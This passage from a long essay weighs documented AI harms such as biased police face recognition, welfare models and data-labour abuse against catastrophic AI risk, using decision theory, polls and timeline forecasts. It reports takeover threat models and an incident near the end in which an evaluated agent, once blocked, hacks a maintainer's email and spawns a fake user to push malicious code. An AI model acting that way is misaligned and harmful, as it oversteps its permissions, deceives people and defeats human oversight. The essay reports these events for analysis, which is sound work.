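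Pettigrew extends the conclusion to people who aren't risk-averse themselves by adapting Buchak's principle about choosing for others. If an acquaintance has either a spasm or a pulled muscle, and heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle agonising, Buchak thinks you should use ice unless you know they would take the gamble. Since we don't know how future people feel about risk, she would have us be very cautious on their behalf.

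Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, objects that there are two ways of respecting a group's attitudes to risk. Suppose two people can each have a welfare of 5, or toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other nothing. Both are risk-averse, with *r*(*p*) = *p*². The toss is certain to produce a total of 11 instead of 10, so a planner who applies risk aversion to the total should toss. But the toss is worth only 2.75 to each person, so both would refuse it. Respecting their attitudes seems to require following what each person would choose. Mogensen argues that this method conflicts with judging acts only by their outcomes and may break down when our choices affect who will exist, and Pettigrew's argument needs a method that works in those cases.

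### When no single probability can be trusted

These rules all assume that the planner has a probability. The economist Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that people treat unknown odds differently from known ones. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think fewer than 30 are black. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think more than 30 are black. No single estimate of the number of black balls fits both choices. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion.

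One way to allow for it is to use a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Under the maxmin rule, the planner works out each option's expected value on every probability in the set, and picks the option whose lowest figure is highest. This seems to favour work on documented harms, whose effects are easier to measure, but the verdict depends on what is uncertain. Take a hospital repair that certainly prevents 500 deaths and a safety programme of the same cost:

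- Suppose the programme's effect is unknown, and it may remove anything from none of the risk to 1 percent of it. On the worst estimate it saves nobody, so the rule favours the repair.
- Suppose instead that it certainly removes 0.001 percent of the risk, but the risk itself may be anything from 0.4 to 10 percent. The outlook is worst at 10 percent, where the programme averts 8,000 deaths, so the rule favours the programme.

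Under a more cautious rule, one option is better than another only if it does better at every probability in the set. In the second case, the programme averts 8,000 deaths at one end of the range and 320 at the other, so this rule would not rank the two options.

Maximin ignores probabilities and compares options only by their worst possible outcomes. Applied literally, it is useless here, because humanity could die out whichever option a government chose. John Rawls thought maximin suitable only when probabilities are unreliable, when people care little about gains above what the safest option guarantees, and when the other options could lead to intolerable results. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner later used these conditions to defend a precautionary principle for problems such as climate change. AI arguably meets the first and third conditions, but the second is harder to meet because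 people waiting for a cure care a great deal about the gains AI might bring.

The best-known precautionary principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, is weaker. It requires only that governments not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This is a good reply to anyone who would wait for proof of catastrophic AI risk before acting, and it equally supports restricting face recognition before anyone has counted the false arrests.

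The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that stronger versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything, because every option carries risk. A ban on advanced AI might prevent human extinction, but it might also delay a vaccine against the next pandemic. Safety work can backfire too. A commenter on *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, an online discussion of AI risk, says most people in the field think some respected safety projects make catastrophe more likely, though they disagree about which ones. So precaution, too, mainly supports cheap measures that governments can reverse, such as incident reporting.

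### Which probability counts for AI

Estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe between 1 and 10 percent are far higher than the mugger's odds, and people who work on the problem often say so when critics compare them to Pascal. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, thinks this reply misses the point. In his example, God will toss a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, and a stranger offers to fix the toss in exchange for your wallet. You should keep your wallet even though the chance of hell is 50 percent, because paying the stranger is extremely unlikely to make a difference. Thornley concludes that the probability that matters is the chance of averting the catastrophe. He thinks this chance is not tiny for a person working on AI safety, since almost anyone is a few acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company.

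A reader replied that the comparison with Pascal usually comes up in arguments about what governments should do. Thornley agreed that a government can plausibly avert a catastrophe if one is likely. The comparison is therefore a weak objection to legislation, unless the particular law would achieve almost nothing. It is a stronger objection when applied to a single donor or researcher.

When a programme removes a fixed share of the risk, the answer still depends on how large the risk is. A published summary of Kosonen's paper *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* gives her conservative estimate that $1 billion spent on AI safety would remove 1 percent of a 0.1 percent risk. That would lower the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000, which is above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's. If the total risk were 10 percent and the same spending removed the same share,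 the reduction would be one in 1,000, which is above both thresholds.

Now consider one donor with $10,000, and assume that each dollar does equally well. Bednets would save about 2.5 lives.

| Total risk | Cut in risk from the gift | Expected lives saved among people alive now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 million | 80 |

At the lower risk, bednets are better even by expected value, so the donor need not worry about fanaticism. That worry arises at 10 percent, where the gift looks far better than bednets but will almost certainly change nothing.

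Kosonen thinks the donor should consider what all the donors achieve together. If an asteroid were approaching and we had many cheap defences, each very unlikely to work, it would be foolish to launch none of them just because each one would probably make no difference. A commenter on the summary objects that a donor controls only one gift, so a utilitarian has no reason to care how likely the whole group is to succeed. That may be right, but a utilitarian who judges the gift alone can use expected value, which also favours giving. To justify refusing, the donor has to apply a probability threshold to each separate act, and a threshold as high as Buffon's would also permit crossing the road without looking.

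Everyday decisions give some reason to count small chances. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, finds it hard to devise a rule that excludes the main longtermist projects without also excluding seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies that such precautions seem sensible because they require so little sacrifice. A career or a large donation is a much greater sacrifice, and the money could save people elsewhere.

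Monton adds that maximising expected value works well over many repeated gambles, but nobody lives long enough to make enough of them. Wilkinson answers that countless people are making moral choices, so the long shots will succeed often enough across the whole group. This argument works for independent gambles such as medical research projects, but less well for AI safety, where all the donations affect the same event.

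The donor's strongest reason for hesitating is doubt about the figure of one in 100 million. A commenter on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* distinguishes small probabilities based on good evidence, such as those for asteroid impacts, from ones that are more or less made up and could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The donor's figure is closer to the second kind. It also leaves out the possibility that the gift raises the risk. Suppose that every gift that makes a difference changes the risk by the same amount, but four in ten raise it. The expected benefit would then fall from 80 lives to 16, and if half raised it, the expected benefit would be zero.

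## Who bears each kind of harm and who decides

A donor whose gift could raise the risk of catastrophe as well as lower it is gambling with other people's lives. A sum of expected deaths does not show whose lives those are, or whether the people had any say. Some documented AI harms fall on people who are already marginalised, but not all do, and only extinction would strike everyone alike. It is often claimed that documented harms in general fall on the marginalised and that any catastrophe would strike everyone alike. If both claims were true, anyone who gives priority to the worse off would have a reason to lean towards documented harms.

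### False matches

Some of the sharpest measurements come from Britain, where police compare images from CCTV and phones with custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run about 25,000 searches a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. The National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, tested how often the software picks somebody out when the person in the image is not in the database. At a low setting, the rate was 0.04 percent for white people, 4 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. The average for Black people hides another gap:

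| Person in the image | False match rate | False matches per 10,000 such searches |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4% | 400 |
| Black man | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black woman | 9.9% | 990 |

How unequal the errors are depends heavily on how closely police require two faces to resemble each other before the system reports a match. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy notes that the separate system London's Metropolitan Police uses on live crowds showed no statistically significant differences by race, age or gender at a strict setting, so the unequal errors are not inherent in the technology. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces successfully pressed to keep using a system they knew to be biased because a more accurate version gave them fewer suspects. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator,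 complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm that it says has no significant bias. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that the department has also asked the police inspectorate to review how forces use the technology.

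The American evidence concerns a small number of arrests. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) cites the Innocence Project, which had confirmed at least seven misidentifications, six of them of Black people. That high share could reflect whom police search for as well as whom the software confuses. By June 2026, CBS News had counted more than a dozen wrongful arrests. Both counts include only cases that came to light. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that police in 32 percent of American jurisdictions used face recognition in 2025, with a plausible range of 25 to 56 percent, up from 20 percent of a sample of cities by 2020. The paper concludes that nobody can tell whether harm is growing faster or slower than use.

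A false facial recognition match does little damage if a detective checks it. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports that Angela Lipps's complaint alleges police treated the match as sufficient grounds for arrest without corroborating it. ID Tech reports that the judge in Alain Vizcay Osorio's case refused the detective immunity at this stage of the suit. If that ruling stands, some of the consequences of skipping the check may shift from the suspect to the officer.

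### Welfare, hiring and work

Some harms fall on poor people because of where institutions use AI. Only people who claim benefits can lose them to a faulty fraud model, even if its errors are spread equally across groups. Spreading the errors equally is also hard. Amsterdam tried to build a fair model for checking welfare applications, according to a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports and MIT Technology Review. The first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than others. After the developers adjusted the training data, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead in a live pilot. It was no better than caseworkers at finding real problems, and the city dropped it.

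Experiments on hiring have found bias in opposite directions. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan gave three language models CVs that were identical except for the names. The models preferred white-associated names in 85 percent of tests and Black-associated names in 9 percent. A year later, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks added realistic details, such as information about the employer, and found that leading models favoured Black and female candidates, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percent. Both experiments tested models rather than employers, so neither measured how many real applicants lost a job. Anyone a program rejects because of their name has a grievance, whichever group the bias favours, but the second result doesn't fit the claim that AI always adds to existing disadvantage.

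The claim fits data work much better. Companies hire people to label the text and images that models learn from, often in countries where wages are low. In January 2023 Time magazine reported that Kenyan workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to train a filter for OpenAI. In 2025 the labour rights group Equidem interviewed more than 100 data labellers and content moderators in countries including Kenya, Ghana and Colombia, and documented dozens of cases of serious psychological harm. Equidem did not sample randomly, so its interviews cannot show how common such harm is, but they do show that some workers in poor countries are harmed by their work on products that mostly earn money elsewhere.

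Who is harmed by sexual deepfakes depends more on gender than on wealth. Security Hero, a company that reviews security products, counted about 96,000 deepfake videos online in 2023. It found that 98 percent were pornographic and that 99 percent of the people in those were women, most of them singers and actresses. Such counts are more likely to include famous women than schoolgirls. When the child-safety group Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for a 2025 report, about one in 17 said somebody had made a fake nude image of them.

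Young workers are a harder case still, because the jobs most exposed to AI tend to be office jobs. In August 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. That year Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no measurable effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. If the American pattern is right, those losing out include junior programmers with degrees, whom few people would call marginalised. In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, 81 percent of Generation Z thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, compared with 66 percent of baby boomers.

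### Who would die in a smaller catastrophe

Extinction would spare nobody. Most estimates of catastrophic risk, though, include events with survivors, and past disasters suggest who they would be.

A 2006 study in The Lancet by Christopher Murray and colleagues may be the closest guide to who would die in an engineered pandemic. They used death registers from the 1918 influenza to estimate what a similar virus would do to the population of 2004. Their central estimate was 62 million deaths, 96 percent of them in the developing world. About four-fifths of humanity lived there, so a person there would have been roughly five or six times as likely to die as someone in a rich country.

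Covid-19 followed this pattern less closely. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. High-income countries had 15 percent of them, close to their share of the world's population, and low-income countries had only 4 percent. Covid mostly killed the old, and poor countries have young populations. But a 2022 review by Andrew Levin and colleagues found that an infected person in a developing country was about twice as likely to die as someone of the same age in a high-income country. A young population would not protect a country from an engineered virus that killed people of all ages. Poor countries would probably also wait longer for treatment, as they did for vaccines. At the start of 2022, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose, compared with more than seven in ten in high-income countries.

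Food shocks raise prices, which hurts poor households more because they spend a larger share of their budgets on food. The International Monetary Fund has estimated that food makes up about 17 percent of household spending in advanced economies and 40 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. If an AI-enabled attack on shipping or finance doubled the price of food, the average household in sub-Saharan Africa would need another 40 percent of its budget to eat as before. Infrastructure failures also hurt the poor more. After Hurricane Maria cut Puerto Rico's electricity for months in 2017, researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths, with a 45 percent higher risk in the poorest municipalities.

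Wealth does not always protect people. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the famine following a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people. In their model, smoke blocks the sun and ruins harvests across the rich north, while Australia still grows enough to feed itself. An AI-enabled cyberattack might also hit rich countries first. The experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues judged information, finance and national security to be the most vulnerable sectors, and those are largest in the most digital economies.

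People with enough money can move somewhere safer or stock a shelter, which might save them from a pandemic but not from a hostile superintelligence. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told The New Yorker in 2016 that he had gas masks, antibiotics and land in Big Sur that he could fly to. Asked about bunkers in 2023, he said that none of it would help if advanced AI went wrong.

That documented harms fall unequally is therefore a poor reason to neglect catastrophic risk. Someone who cares about Kenyan data workers also has reason to worry about a pandemic that would kill Kenyans at several times the rate of Californians. Safety funders likewise have reason to pay for defences that would reach Kenya, such as stockpiles and disease monitoring, instead of assuming that whatever protects the United States protects everyone.

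### Who gains, and who agreed

Developers' gains from a risky system come early and are concentrated in a few companies, while the danger spreads across the world. The Delphi panel saw a version of this mismatch, judging users and the public most vulnerable and AI developers and governments most responsible. How much risk a person should accept depends on what they expect to gain. Let *g* be the gain if all goes well, as a fraction of what the rest of that person's life is already worth to them. If the alternative is death, someone who maximises expected value should accept any chance of death below

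*g* ÷ (1 + *g*).

An executive who expects AI to make the rest of life 50 percent better (*g* = 0.5) should accept a risk of up to one in three. A farmer who expects a 5 percent improvement should refuse any risk above 4.8 percent. If the risk is 10 percent and the executive decides, the farmer has to take a gamble that is bad for them by their own estimate. Under the same formula, someone dying of a disease that AI might cure has a very large *g* and should accept a much higher risk. Poverty could also make people more willing to take the risk, provided the benefits reached them.

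People who build AI rate its benefits against its risks more favourably than the public does. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 and found that 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57 percent of the British public in an earlier official survey. The researchers may know more, but they were not a cross-section of the people AI affects. Of those surveyed, 81 percent were men and only 17 percent worked in low- and middle-income countries. Those who thought human-level AI inevitable were also keener to develop it as fast as possible. Among the public, excitement about AI rises with income. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 52 percent of Americans in households earning over $200,000 were excited about AI, against 29 percent in households earning under $50,000, though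 their levels of concern were almost the same, at 76 and 79 percent. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country survey, measures perceived benefits and risks on separate scales because someone can expect plenty of both.

When several companies can each go ahead alone, the least cautious one decides for everyone. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in 2016. Suppose five developers consider a step that is too dangerous, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of misjudging it as safe. The chance that at least one takes it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. Competition makes this worse. Growiec and Prettner expect firms to hand decisions to AI because rivals that do so would otherwise undercut them, so people could lose control without anyone choosing it.

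The American public would choose more caution. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published in September, found that 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 74 percent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Thirty percent wanted development of powerful systems to stop until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted it to slow down. In May, YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) found that only 2 percent thought progress was too slow.

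Americans are about 4 percent of humanity, and opinions of AI differ elsewhere. In a 2024 Ipsos poll of 32 countries, 80 percent of Indonesians thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos polls online, so its samples in poorer countries overrepresent urban and educated people. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, only 12 percent of Kenyans had heard a lot about AI, compared with about half of Americans. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025) reports that worry about losing jobs to AI in Latin America peaked in 2018 and then levelled off. Pollsters have asked about extinction mostly in rich countries, so nobody can say with confidence what risk Kenyans or Indonesians would accept. People in either country also cannot vote for the governments with power over the leading companies.

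In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) made a similar complaint about the people who study extinction. They argue that the field grew out of a "techno-utopian" outlook that combines transhumanism (the hope that humans will become something greater), the aim of maximising total wellbeing, and strong longtermism. Few people hold all three views. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured judging acts by their consequences. In another, 90 percent of respondents from a transhumanist association were men. Billionaires fund much of the field, and most of it is in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area.

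Cremer and Kemp say this does not show whether the outlook is true. It matters because values decide what counts as a risk. A transhumanist may regard stalled technology as an existential catastrophe, while others would be content with a stable and equal world that never leaves Earth. Bostrom has discussed worldwide surveillance as a defence against dangerous inventions, but some people would fear the surveillance more than the inventions. When Toby Ord writes that "we" could steer humanity to safety and then reflect on its future, Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" are. They want researchers to study what could kill everyone separately from debate over which futures are best, and they want deliberative democratic processes to decide which risks are worth taking.

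Their criticism is strongest against the case for AI safety that relies on trillions of future lives. It is much weaker against the case for preventing the deaths of people now alive, since they accept that very different moral theories have reason to oppose extinction. Some of it is also out of date. In 2021 they objected that Ord recommended research on safe AI instead of delaying or stopping the technology. The bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would stop the technology, and the Statement on Superintelligence makes strong public support a condition for going ahead.

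### Whether extinction is a worry of the privileged

Polls give little support to the idea that fear of extinction is a luxury for people without more pressing troubles, which critics often infer from the field's wealthy funders. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38 percent who were very concerned. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares two earlier surveys, in which 70 percent of American voters endorsed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in 2023 but only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. The surveys differed in year and method, so the gap may not be exact, but it runs against the stereotype. People who have worked in the technology industry are about as worried as Americans overall. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and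 Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 43 percent of them worried that some technology would end the human race, compared with 41 percent of all Americans.

Gender divides opinion more clearly. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 44 percent of women and 32 percent of men were very concerned about AI in general. Politics has started to matter as well. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 percent of liberals now worry about this, up from 42 percent in 2023, while conservatives have stayed at about 45 percent.

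On the other side, O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers what one thing worried them most, and only 3 percent named existential risk. They see this as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets. But the question asked only for a top worry, and coders sorted the answers into about 50 categories. Adding the neighbouring categories (alignment and control, superintelligence, unspecified safety fears and loss of human agency) raises the share to as much as 12 percent. Bias, privacy and inequality together also come to about 12 percent. By this measure, only a minority of researchers worry most about either camp's typical concerns, and more worry about people misusing AI. The survey also took place two years before AI agents broke out of their tests and attacked other companies.

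*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a June poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. Most people who share the safety researchers' fear therefore do not share their priorities. The critics are partly right in that sense, though the 6 percent covers all concerns about AI, including false arrests. Because so few people vote on AI, an election gives a government little authority to claim that the public has agreed to the risk.

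## Whether short timelines remove the choice between present and future

People who fear extinction from AI but rank it low among their worries may think of it as a problem for later. Some researchers now think it could happen within a few years. If they are right, caring about AI catastrophe does not require caring about people who do not yet exist:

1. AI able to kill most of humanity may exist within a few years.
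2. There is a substantial chance that it will do so.
3. Nearly everyone it would kill is therefore already alive.
4. So anyone who cares about the deaths of living people has reason to prevent it, whatever they think about future generations.

If the catastrophe came in 2029, the only victims not alive today would be very young children, whereas by 2100 most of today's adults would already have died of something else. The argument depends on its first two steps, which are forecasts.

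### The warnings of autumn 2026

Several researchers backed Jacob Coxon's warning in September. Evan Hubinger estimated the risk at more than 10 percent within a decade. Constantin reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent risk of extinction was "not unreasonable", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

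The most detailed warning came from Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September. In November he gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto. Shivaune Field quotes him in *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026) as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and run the world, with people as powerless to stop them as an ordinary citizen would be to stop the US military. Wells reports in *Driverless* (2026) that Christiano put the chance of a takeover at about even if companies develop AI as fast as they can.

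Christiano's other figures describe different events and periods. On a podcast the following week, he said the risk of takeover over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, quotes a figure of perhaps 20 percent for the chance that within a year AI has killed or enslaved you, or disrupted your life through collateral damage. Neither figure is an estimate of the risk of extinction. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but he also thinks people might survive one.

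Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon offered no proof and named no project to stop or law to pass. Christiano, by contrast, proposes that companies stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft, which he thinks would take at least several months. Otherwise, he argues, a rival could steal their methods and race ahead if they later slowed down for safety.

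### How the forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, publishes forecast dates that readers can compare over time. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), treated 2027 as the most likely year for AI that could outperform people at almost everything, though the forecasters' medians (the dates by which they thought it had an even chance of arriving) were later. For a while progress was slower than the scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent.

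The dates then moved closer. One milestone is the "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it. Around the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for reaching it was late 2029. By April his median was mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). By August it was November 2027, though *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shows wide disagreement within the group. Eli Lifland's median was January 2030, and he saw a one-in-ten chance that the automated coder would arrive after 2070.

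In November the whole group forecast that a more advanced milestone would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. This is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work arrives before 2028. They changed their minds mainly because METR, which measures AI abilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate. The group's own model had put the chance of AI causing a speed-up that large at less than 4 percent.

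Others have also underestimated recent progress. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person about 24 hours. By early March, a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of about 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative.

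These revisions make the first step of the argument more plausible, but a forecast that can move by more than two years in three months is not a firm basis for a date. The revisions also concern AI's capabilities rather than the chance that it will kill people. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at only 1 percent, even if progress is rapid.

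### What a large cut in risk does to individual claims

If a policy halved Hubinger's 10 percent risk, each person's chance of dying would fall by five percentage points, or one in 20. That is 100,000 times the reduction in Emma Curran's example, where AI research lowers each citizen's risk by one in two million.

Most objections to adding up tiny benefits don't apply to a one-in-20 chance of death, which is 500 times Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000 for ignoring a small chance. The relevant claims view depends on what risks people may refuse. Someone may have to cross a road to save a choking child when the danger to him is tiny, but few people would say he must accept a one-in-20 chance of being killed. If he may refuse, each person's claim to the policy is strong enough to be weighed against a dying patient's claim. Across eight billion people, a one-in-20 chance of death amounts to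 400 million expected deaths.

Under strict pairwise comparison, however, one patient who will die without treatment still outweighs the policy, because treatment raises their chance of survival by nearly 100 percentage points. But this view does little to support most work on documented harms. Repairing a hospital tool that kills one patient in 100,000 gives each patient a claim 5,000 times weaker than a claim to the policy. Bednets do better but still lose. At about $3 a net and $4,000 per life saved, a net lowers its recipient's risk of death by roughly one in 1,300, so a claim to the policy is about 65 times stronger. This reverses the case for bednets made by Rethink Priorities, which accepted that this could happen.

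The case is harder with the Forecasting Research Institute's lower figure of 1 percent. Halving a 1 percent risk of an event that kills between a tenth and all of humanity would lower each person's risk by between one in 2,000 and one in 200. The lower end is roughly an American's chance of dying in a car accident over five years. People disagree about whether Harry may refuse a risk of that size, so it is unclear what the relevant claims view implies here.

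### Why a donor is not in the position of a government

A donor who accepts Hubinger's figure may still be able to fund only a tiny fraction of the policy. Suppose, for illustration, that halving the risk would cost $100 billion and that each dollar does equal good. A gift of $10,000 would buy one ten-millionth of the reduction and lower each person's risk by one in 200 million, a hundredth of the reduction in Curran's example. The gift would still avert 40 expected deaths, against 2.5 if spent on bednets, but a donor who refuses to add up tiny claims has the same reason as before to choose bednets.

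This can be resisted using T. M. Scanlon's theory, which tests general principles by whether people could reasonably reject them. Each person could strongly object to a principle that excused every donor whose share was tiny, because it would leave them facing the full extra one-in-20 risk. This reply is weaker if few other donors will contribute, since contributing would then do little to protect anyone.

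A government can tax, pass laws and stop companies from training new models, so a single decision might produce much of the five-point cut, but it can't command developers in other countries. Some company employees may also have unusual influence. Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

Short timelines also change what is worth funding. A research programme that takes ten years to produce results would not protect against a disaster three years from now. Better security, containment and the ability to halt development could all help sooner, but each depends more on companies and governments than on individual donations.

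### What short timelines leave open

A catastrophe that may come soon is still uncertain. On Hubinger's figure, if we halved the risk, the most likely outcome is that everybody would have survived anyway. Its victims are also not identified the way Angela Lipps was. If AI were going to kill everyone, we could list the victims today, but nobody knows whether any of them is in danger. If a takeover killed only some people, nobody could say in advance which ones.

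Short timelines do not change the claims of people already harmed either. The Australian government owed refunds to the people it had billed for false debts, whether disaster was three or three hundred years away. If anything, a short horizon is a reason to pay sooner, because victims may have less time to benefit.

Gary Marcus, who expects no machine takeover soon, has no reason to accept the argument. He can agree that living people matter most and still conclude that governments should concentrate on the harms AI is already causing. Anyone who accepts the forecasts should also expect many of those harms to grow quickly. If AI can do all white-collar work before 2028, millions of people could lose their incomes even without a catastrophe. Recorded AI incidents are already rising, though that may partly reflect better reporting.

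Faster progress also produces more cases that belong to both kinds of harm. In his lecture, Christiano described a Claude agent that the UK AI Security Institute was evaluating earlier this year. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer blocked it, it hacked the maintainer's email and created a second agent that posed as a user and argued for accepting the code.

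### The cost of waiting

Concern for living people can also be a reason to develop advanced AI quickly. About 170,000 people die every day, and advanced AI might prevent many future deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette.

His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. If superintelligence went well, he assumes it would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, then launching now gives people more expected years than never launching when

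(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97 percent. The result depends on a vast gain in lifespan that counts in full. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. If people discounted future years by 3 percent annually, it would be about 44 percent even with the full gain. All these limits are above Hubinger's 10 percent.

Never launching is not the only alternative, because safety research may lower the risk during a delay. Bostrom calculates the best delay as

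*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p*₀ is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, people should launch at once. In effect, people should wait as long as another year of safety work lowers the risk of the launch by more than their chance of dying during that year.

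Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5 percent, which is one divided by 40 years. At that rate 200 million people would die each year. The real figure is about 62 million, or 0.8 percent, because most deaths come in old age. The difference matters a great deal if safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year:

| Risk of launching today | Best delay at a 2.5% death rate | Best delay at a 0.8% death rate |
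|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 weeks | 5.3 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 7.3 years | 12.5 years |

The times in the right-hand column are somewhat too long, because people alive now will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, his simple model makes a short wait look better than it should.

Bostrom's more elaborate models usually favour moving quickly until the technology exists, then pausing for months or a few years while researchers can test the system itself. Christiano wants a pause now, because someone could steal the methods before then. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could move development to less careful countries or to the military, or become a permanent ban. He says his analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

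He also argues that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He rejects the idea that older people have weaker claims because they have already lived longer. If a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 without a treatment, he thinks they have equal claims to it. That seems right, but a failed launch would kill 10-year-olds who would otherwise have lived to 70. An ex post prioritarian would count those deaths heavily.

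In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's argument, guessing that most people would not accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He also thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's people, a requirement Bostrom does not discuss. When readers raised similar worries under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct view, but that it could be part of a more plausible one.

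Häggström also objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, who make a large difference to how long people should wait. With a 10 percent risk that falls by a fifth each year, someone who counts only the living would launch after about five years, when the risk was still about 3 percent. A longtermist who accepted Bostrom's own 2003 argument about delay would keep waiting.

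## How people perceive vivid harms and abstract catastrophe

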